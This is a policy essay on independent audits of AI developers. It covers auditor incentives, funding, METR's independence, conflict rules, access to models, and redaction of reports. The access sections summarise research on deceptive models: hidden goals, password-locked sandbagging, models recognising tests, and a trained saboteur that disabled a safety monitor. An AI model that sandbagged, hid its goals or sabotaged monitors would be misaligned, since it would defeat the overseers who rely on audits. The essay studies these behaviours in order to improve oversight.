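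Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the cuts. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

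The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy pay began, which is weaker evidence that the pay had an effect. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. Backchecks alone would do little while plants could still reward a lenient auditor with more work, and random assignment alone would leave auditors free to take bribes or skip the measurements.

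### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. But Duflo and her colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs in several ways that would make the reform harder to copy.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. In autumn 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors, including METR, and Anthropic named three, METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A lottery among so few candidates would still make an auditor's next contract depend less on a favourable report, but a single conflict of interest or full schedule could leave almost nobody to draw. A new auditor would also need weeks to learn the developer's systems, so assigning one for several years would make more sense than drawing again for every model.

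AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number, and a second AI auditor could rerun some of the first one's tests on a saved copy of the model with the same settings. But two honest experts may disagree about whether a company's safety argument is convincing, and no instrument can measure that. Linking an auditor's pay to agreement with a second auditor could therefore punish the one who noticed something unusual.

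A developer may have good reason to refuse an auditor whose poor security or ties to a competitor could expose its secrets. But an unlimited right to refuse would let it reject strict auditors until it got a lenient one. As a compromise, the developer could object only in writing and on listed grounds, and the body that assigns auditors would decide.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish plants, and in the year before the study it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of them. Honest reports gave the plants a reason to clean up because the regulator might act on them. The auditor under the White House accord reports to a committee of the developer's board, so the same reform might produce more honest reports without making the models safer.

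### Who could pay

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. There are five main candidates.

| Who pays | Main advantage | What could still bias the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The audited developer | The company that creates the risk bears the cost | The developer can reward leniency if it also chooses the auditor |
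| A pool funded by all developers | No single developer controls the fee | Developers may jointly prefer cheap, narrow audits |
| Government | Officials can back the auditor with legal powers | Political pressure, or the government's own interest in using AI |
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge the risk | They care mainly about losses they have insured |
| Philanthropic donors | The auditor needs no money from the industry | Donors' investments and priorities; the developer still controls access |

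Insurers have perhaps the most appealing incentive. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has combined inspection with insurance since 1866, because an exploding boiler costs the insurer money. But an insurer whose AI policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount from a $50 million accident as from a $5 billion one, so it has little financial reason to investigate the worst risks. It may also prefer to keep the audit report private.

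Governments can raise enough money and could require developers to cooperate, but they would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a new administration might cut the budget. Donors can move faster, but they seem unlikely to pay indefinitely for audits of some of the world's richest companies.

A pool seems the best long-term option, provided that developers don't control it. Each developer could pay a levy based on its revenue or computing power, and an independent body could assign and pay the auditors. The Gujarat study supports central payment in general, but it didn't test an industry levy, because the researchers raised the money themselves.

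A pool would take time to set up. Until then, a developer can pay for its audit without choosing the auditor, and the incentive model suggests that who chooses matters more than who pays. A fixed fee from the developer gives the auditor little reason to favor it if the developer can't cancel the fee or award the next contract.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

Anthropic uses both paid and unpaid evaluators. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary of the work before METR approved it, so an evaluator that charges no fee can depend on the developer in other ways.

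Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area, but the price of an audit can't be inferred from that plan.

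A large consulting firm can supply far more people than a small nonprofit, but it also has more ways to earn money from the developer's success. In *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) points out that Accenture already uses Anthropic's coding tool and helps other companies deploy its models. Anthropic reasonably regards Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage. But a finding that delayed a new model might also delay Accenture's projects for its own clients.

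Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, is probably too large to depend on one such client, but the partners who manage that client's account may depend on it. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had revenue of more than $9 billion. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. These fees were a small share of the firm's income but extremely important to the Houston office that did the work. Andersen collapsed after the Enron fraud came to light.

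OpenAI began its embedded assessments with four assessors it chose itself: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz considers all four credible choices. METR takes no money from AI companies, but readers of the other three assessors' reports will need to know whether OpenAI paid for the work, and how much.

### The dispute over METR

METR gets its income mainly from donations, with a small part coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It lists The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute among its supporters. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but it accepts a significant amount of free model use ("tokens") from developers. Its conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

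Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as a possible embedded evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In response, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the arrangement falls well short of independence.

Gyges thinks the most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these relationships would disqualify a financial auditor.

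Gyges also objects to METR's funding. Tokens are the main product that AI companies sell, so free tokens worth millions of dollars resemble a payment. Some of METR's money may also be indirectly connected to Anthropic's investors. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the programme. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

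Two further objections concern the imbalance of power between METR and Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't end its regulator's access.

METR's record is the best reply to the concern that an evaluator will only want to please the company. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on answers to more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's report, and METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but openly disagreed with the company by finding it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The same day, METR disclosed that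 Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence in a related assessment.

The objection to free tokens is weaker when they are used for audits, because an evaluator has to run the model to test it, much as an accountant has to see the accounts. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and it could avoid that part of the conflict of interest by paying for those tokens.

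The record doesn't resolve the objections about power. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's autumn assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with around fifteen interviews. That is enough to examine one question in depth, but far too little to supervise the whole company. METR has no contract fees to lose, but it could lose access, so in the incentive model the value of future access would replace the value of future contracts. METR's disagreement in November does not appear to have forced Anthropic to delay a profitable model, so we don't know whether METR would keep its access after a disagreement that did.

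METR never claimed this kind of power. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Gyges is therefore right that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was misleading, but METR's published work is still useful evidence about Anthropic.

### Conflict rules and cooling-off periods

METR's ties are fairly typical of the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. Many of its members share funders, and people move between them and the AI companies. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

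The forum has its own independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it, or have a job offer pending. The article also objects that the standard is too lenient about family ties, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical, a founder gives his sister his shares in their AI company, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

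Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A ban on holding shares or considering a job offer during an audit would exclude very few qualified people. A long ban on former employees would exclude many more, because many people who understand how developers train frontier models learned it by working for one. Disclosure may be enough for a job that ended years ago, but someone who recently helped build the model should not audit it.

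A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for the auditor and working for the company. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in either direction. It stops a former employee from judging recent colleagues, and makes it harder for a developer to reward a lenient auditor with a job. US law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Cooling-off periods now appear in AI contracts too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on them and on conflict disclosures.

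### Should auditors need accreditation?

Companies that sell assurance want formal accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that an auditor is competent and impartial. Desai, whose firm would probably gain customers from stricter rules, calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of auditors' work.

Her proposals could still help. In the incentive model, reviewing auditors' work raises the chance of detection, and accreditation that can be revoked increases the penalty. But the auditors in Gujarat could already lose their certificates, and the old system still produced widespread false reports. Accreditation is unlikely to work if nobody checks the audits and developers can still choose the most lenient accredited firm.

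It could also exclude the wrong people, because a scheme based on security audits might favour firms with well-documented procedures over small research groups that know much more about how models behave. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different strengths, and that neither background qualifies somebody to assess every part of an AI system. An accrediting body could license each group for different tasks and require a mixed team to audit a whole company.

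### Terms of a sound commission

The contract should state the audit's scope, including which models, systems and departments the auditor will examine and which it will not. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a narrow scope, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work, which should stop readers from mistaking it for an audit of the whole company. The contract should also let the auditor request a wider scope if the evidence warrants it and record any refusal.

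An independent body, rather than the executives whose work is being audited, should choose the auditor, by lot if there are enough qualified candidates. Until such a body exists, the independent committee of the developer's board could choose the auditor and publish its reasons. It should rule out any firm that helped design the controls.

The fee should be fixed in advance, high enough to pay for the work, and payable regardless of what the auditor finds. A very low price is a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat. The auditor should publish the fee, any free tokens it gets from the developer, and any other business it has with them.

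The right length for an auditor's term depends on the scope of the audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's internal alignment evaluations, which is reasonable for a task that narrow. For an audit of a whole company, a single term of around three years, with no renewal, would give the auditor time to learn the systems. Much like a lottery, it would also remove the incentive to please the developer in order to be renewed. The auditor might still want a reputation for leniency to attract other developers, so somebody should check a sample of its work.

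The developer should be able to dismiss the auditor only for listed reasons, such as a serious security breach, and should have to give the board committee its reasons in writing. Cutting off the auditor's access should count as dismissal. The auditor should keep its fee for the work done and be free to announce its dismissal. These terms would make it harder for a developer to remove an auditor for an unwelcome finding, though they would not give METR the authority of a bank supervisor.

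Finally, the contract should set a cooling-off period of perhaps a year before anyone can move from the developer to the audit team or from the audit team to the developer. An auditor who receives a job offer from the developer during the audit should report it the same day, and leave the team if they want to consider it.

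## What must auditors be able to see and test?

A fully independent auditor can still miss a dangerous fault if the developer doesn't give it the access needed to find it. Up to the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading models relied mostly on sending queries to a model and reading its answers. By late 2026, a few outside evaluators could also see unreleased models, raw chains of thought and some internal records. The access an auditor needs depends on the claim it has to check. Queries may be enough to show that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but they are a poor way to show that a model has no hidden goal.

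### The grades of access

Queries let an auditor find faults that appear in ordinary answers. For example, an auditor could ask a chatbot in fifty different wordings for a program to lock a hospital's files, and count how often it complies. Complying even once would prove that the guardrails can fail. If the chatbot refused all fifty requests, it might still comply with another wording.

The next grade adds the raw chain of thought and the logits, the scores that determine how likely each possible next word is. The chain of thought may show whether the model refused because the program would harm patients or because it suspected a test. Logits can reveal near misses, such as a refusal when the model was almost as likely to write the code. Developers often hide both from customers, partly because competitors could use them to train their own models.

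A chain of thought helps auditors most when it includes the model's actual reasons for its answers. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor searched for clinical biases that researchers had planted in a set of models. With black-box tools, it succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias in their reasoning (correlation 0.79). Such an auditor may therefore do worst on a model whose reasoning leaves out the reasons for its answers.

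With the weights, an auditor can study activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a request. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Comparing its answers to conservatives and liberals can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If a classifier can't use the model's activations to distinguish the two groups, that is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander, because it can hardly adapt to a difference its activations don't reflect. The weights also let an auditor calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing at new wordings.

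Training data can show where a fault came from. Researchers have found hateful content and child abuse material in widely used datasets, where others had overlooked it. The data might also show that a model was trained on the questions in a safety test, which would make its score almost meaningless.

Auditors can learn how the company behaves from its staff and records, what its models did during internal use from logs, and what the developer already knew from internal test results. Studying the weights would not reveal that a manager had overruled the safety team. An auditor can get these kinds of access in any order, and might interview twenty employees without examining the weights. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that says only that the auditor had "deep access".

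### The case against query-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than querying the model. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and will probably miss a fault that appears only after a rare trigger phrase. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't rely on the model's explanations of its answers, because these often don't match how it reached them.

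Source code reveals little about what a neural network has learned. Google therefore had a point in 2021 when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs, though Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The argument doesn't apply to weights, training data or internal records.

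The best argument for queries is that they test the system people actually use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access gives concrete evidence about a specific system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor may need little beyond queries to check whether a product refuses certain requests, but needs another form of access to check whether the model is hiding something.

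### The hidden-objective experiment

The best-known test of what access adds to an audit is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a language model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model in three stages to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes or for answers that recommend films. The researchers then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to hide its goal under questioning. The model also exploited the biases they had held back from the second stage, which suggests that it had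 learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Between them they used behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into patterns people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the goal.

This result supports Casper and colleagues, but only weakly. Only one team had restricted access, and it could have failed because it was a weaker team. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the biases outright. A real developer's training data is unlikely to describe the model's secret goal.

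The replication, built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, was harder to investigate with queries. In the original experiment, asking the model to continue a text about "the assistant" revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples, but in the replication this almost never worked. The researchers did find a pattern in the activations that appeared when the model exploited a bias. They didn't run the game with human teams, however, so we don't know whether the pattern would have helped an auditor find the goal.

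A larger benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), complicates the case for deep access. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and each trained not to confess. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and guessed up to ten times per run.

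The auditor found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best tool, which didn't use the model's weights. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's activations did worse on average than the best black-box tools, although they helped in some cases. For example, on one version of a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, conversation alone exposed the scepticism in one run out of 16, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to eight. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

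These results don't show that a customer's access is enough. Customers usually can't choose the first words of a chatbot's answer or make it continue raw text, so an auditor would need the developer's permission for those tests too. The AI auditor was also poor at following up clues. One model had a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have done better. The auditor had no access to the training data, which had helped the human teams.

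*Would this change your answer* (2026) points out that researchers in experiments of this kind implant the behaviours with narrow training, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds an implanted behaviour would also find one that arose naturally. *AuditBench* itself suggests that implanted behaviours may be easier to find. Nobody can yet say which tool would work on a real hidden goal in a frontier model, so an auditor should probably get several kinds of access and try several tools.

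### Testing a modified copy

An auditor can learn more by changing a model than by questioning it. Modification for testing means changing a separate copy to learn how it behaves. The model that customers use stays the same. (Whether an auditor should ever change that one is a separate dispute.)

An auditor can switch off the filters around the copy and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, but the models often retain the knowledge needed to answer them. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training with a few harmful examples. An auditor who does the same to a copy can estimate what a thief could do with stolen weights. The auditor can't learn this by questioning the original model, because it will refuse.

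Fine-tuning can also expose sandbagging, in which a model hides abilities during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, tested this with five models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team had trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest. To mislead the auditors, the red team had also given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

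The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models without permission to train them. They judged only one correctly, missing a sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. They then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of the sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, and the auditors still judged only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

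Fine-tuning therefore worked much better for measuring ability than for proving concealment. That may be good enough for many audits. If a model can help make a weapon after training on one example, the developer needs stronger guardrails whether or not the model was hiding the ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than those a model hides for its own reasons. They used only ten models across the practice and final games, too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

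A third technique is to alter the activations while the copy runs. An auditor might compare the activations behind honest and dishonest answers, then add the difference to push the copy towards honesty. In *AuditBench*, this lowered the AI auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions, and the auditor wasted time following them up. A confession from an altered copy is a reason to investigate the original, but an auditor shouldn't report it as a finding without other evidence.

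### Models that recognise a test

Auditors assume that a model will behave in use much as it did in the test. This assumption fails if the model can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this awareness as one of three reasons why testing only the final version of a model is insufficient.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, an auditor who runs 1,000 of them should expect about one failure, while 1,000 real situations would produce about ten. Running more tests of the same kind would make this underestimate look more precise without correcting it. Tests can also overestimate misbehaviour, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things it wouldn't do in a real situation.

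Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) recorded an example of this reasoning in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. In one test, an employee ordered a saboteur to release another model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage, considered whether the situation was a test, and noted that obeying the rules might earn it more freedom later. It then refused the order, which an auditor who saw only the refusal would have judged to be good behaviour.

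The researchers mixed the three saboteurs with two harmless models and asked a human auditor to tell them apart. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the human then identified all five models correctly within two hours. In one conversation, a saboteur had "repaired" a crashing safety monitor by changing it so that it no longer looked for misbehaviour. Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because it lost the incriminating conversations when summarising thousands of results. So the auditor needed the conversations as well as the scores.

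An outside auditor would face a harder test than this one. The human auditor worked at Anthropic and did similar work before its real releases. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on tasks unrelated to Anthropic, so someone who didn't know how the company used its models might have tested them in the wrong setting. The researchers also didn't train the saboteurs to hide their aims or to notice tests, and they name both as gaps for future work.

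Auditors can partly compensate for a model's ability to recognise tests. They can base tests on real tasks from the developer's logs, read raw chains of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, or alter a copy of the model so that it is less likely to recognise one. They can also examine what the model did during real internal use, when it was not being tested. None of these methods is fully reliable, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down. All of them require more access than an ordinary customer has.

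### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers' most serious objection to deeper access is the security risk. Nobody could undo a leak of the weights, and a leak of training methods could help competitors, including less careful ones.

Casper and colleagues propose keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Auditors could submit their analyses to run on the developer's computers, perhaps after practising on a mock model. Those who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects on site, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements, with penalties for breaches, would cover what auditors remember. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

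The comparison with employees is persuasive for a small team, though each auditor is an extra person who could leak something. With the remote option, someone might be able to reconstruct the weights by combining the results of different requests. Casper and colleagues describe the design of such systems as an open research problem, and suggest that developers be able to challenge particular requests before an arbiter. Companies seem to have accepted the on-site solution at least in part. OpenAI, for example, lists a secure on-site environment among its rules for embedded assessments.

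Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, who spend far more on training than an audit would cost. Their engineers' time is probably scarcer than money. Finding the right settings for fine-tuning a model can take weeks or months, and the company's own code and advice would save an auditor much of that work, but its engineers would have to provide them. This would be harder for a small developer, which is a reason to base the level of access on the level of risk. Developers may also fear that an auditor will find something embarrassing or legally damaging. Such findings would harm them, but an audit is meant to uncover these problems.

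### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

The first embedded arrangements differ greatly in what evaluators can see. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for successful answers or actions.

| Arrangement | Team and length | What it can examine | Main limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Anthropic can end the access |
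| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; related training data; monitoring records | Substantive talks with employees who lack prior approval must involve OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected internal evaluations; safety documents | OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests |
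| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, sampled outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is the broadest. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic gave the METR team company hardware, a place to work and access to its systems. This lets METR follow up clues that nobody anticipated when the two sides signed the agreement. But METR found that much of the non-public evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to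 Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

OpenAI's agreements give each assessor a topic. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Transluce can run some of its own tests and will publish which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make the models safer, but it's harder to describe as an audit.

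In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. It then agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

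By December, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said that in OpenAI's reading the pilot extended only to part of the training of a single model. Even before that, Apollo had said the terms fell short of what it considers a credible embedded evaluation. The restriction matters because a clean result from part of one model's training could not confirm the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, although one bad case would disprove it.

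### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares that promise with the terms OpenAI announced in November. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessor groups had very narrow scopes and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed.

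OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

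Ahmad's argument is reasonable for a narrow technical question, because an assessor studying one training run doesn't need to read the whole company's messages. But the argument relies on OpenAI knowing in advance which evidence matters, and an outside assessor is useful partly because the company may be wrong about that. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start small, but not why Altman promised more two months earlier. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step towards the original promise.

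Conversations with employees are especially sensitive because OpenAI has dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR. A company must be able to act against leaks, or it could not safely let outsiders in. But employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may say less to an assessor, even in an approved interview. An access agreement could reduce this problem by listing the subjects that any employee may discuss with the assessor without permission and banning retaliation against those who do.

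## What should an audit report disclose, and who may redact it?

Auditors usually see more than they can publish. Under the agreements of late 2026, a developer can generally remove confidential information from an auditor's public report, but can't stop the auditor from publishing its conclusions or telling readers that information was removed. These terms are much better than the ones METR accepted a few years earlier. Their main weakness is that the developer still largely decides what is confidential.

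### What a usable report contains

A reader of the public report should be able to tell what the auditor examined, what it concluded, and how far to trust the conclusion. The table lists ten things the report needs for this. The examples come from an invented audit of the chatbot that a customer asked to write a program that would lock a hospital's files.

| Part of the report | What readers need to know | Invented example |
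|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, systems and departments the auditor examined | The public chatbot and its filters, as of 3 March |
| Access received | What the auditor asked for and what it got | Asked for six months of logs and received one |
| Methods | Enough detail for another expert to judge the tests | 300 requests for ransom programs, chosen at random from a list in 12 languages |
| Findings | The results, including unfavourable ones | The chatbot refused all 300 |
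| Confidence | How strongly the evidence supports each finding | High for plain requests, low for skilled attackers |
| Exclusions | What the auditor did not examine | Internal coding agents; protection of the weights |
| Conflicts | Fees, free tokens, recent jobs and close relationships | A fixed fee of $1.2 million; one team member left the developer in 2023 |
| Redactions | What kind of material is missing, why, and whether it affects the conclusions | Two passages on how the filter works; no effect |
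| Developer's response | Whether it agrees and what it will change | Agrees, and will supply the other logs by 1 May |
| Expiry condition | Which changes end the conclusions | Any retraining, any change to the filter, or 12 months |

Readers can easily make too much of a clean result like this one, which lets the auditor say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. A chatbot that would comply with 1% of such requests would still refuse 300 in a row about one time in twenty (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). The 1% bound also only holds for requests like those on the auditor's list. Criminals don't choose their wording at random, so the report should say how the auditor made the list.

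An audit report should include the developer's response, which may otherwise come late. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's 5 November estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A month later, Anthropic broadly agreed with METR in a letter to a British parliamentary committee. Investors might have wanted to know this sooner, since Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month.

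The expiry condition matters because developers replace their models quickly. On the same day in November, METR published its judgement that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had as of 15 July was low, but Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 by then. METR dated its conclusion clearly, but a reader who remembered only "METR found low risk" would apply it to models it didn't cover.

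### The full version and the public version

Auditors usually protect secrets by writing two versions of the report. The full version goes to the developer's board and, where the law provides for it, to a regulator. The public gets a version without the confidential passages. Under its agreement with OpenAI, for example, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a version that OpenAI has had the chance to redact.

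The public and private versions of a report can leave readers with different impressions even if every sentence in both is true. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but said the speedup was less than twofold. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers know this only because METR saw the private version and was free to describe the difference.

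Somebody outside the company should compare the redacted and unredacted versions. METR did this in October 2025 with drafts of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, and found that the public version accurately marked where Anthropic had removed something.

A developer can also keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything, by never including it. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it did not publish. METR noted that the report contained no specific redactions for it to comment on, and that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to exclude the underlying evidence. Counting redactions would therefore not have shown that any evidence was withheld.

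If only the board receives the full version, it is also a weak substitute for the public, because its members have a duty to the company and may have approved the decisions that the auditor criticises. A regulator with a copy could check whether the board acted on the findings and whether the public version was a fair summary.

### How METR's publication terms changed

In its early pilots, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found. Later agreements let it publish, but some required it to get the company's approval first. In August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before publication. Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. According to Sato, none affected METR's conclusions.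 But an evaluator that needs a company's approval may also leave out things it expects the company to reject, and a list of redactions would not show these omissions.

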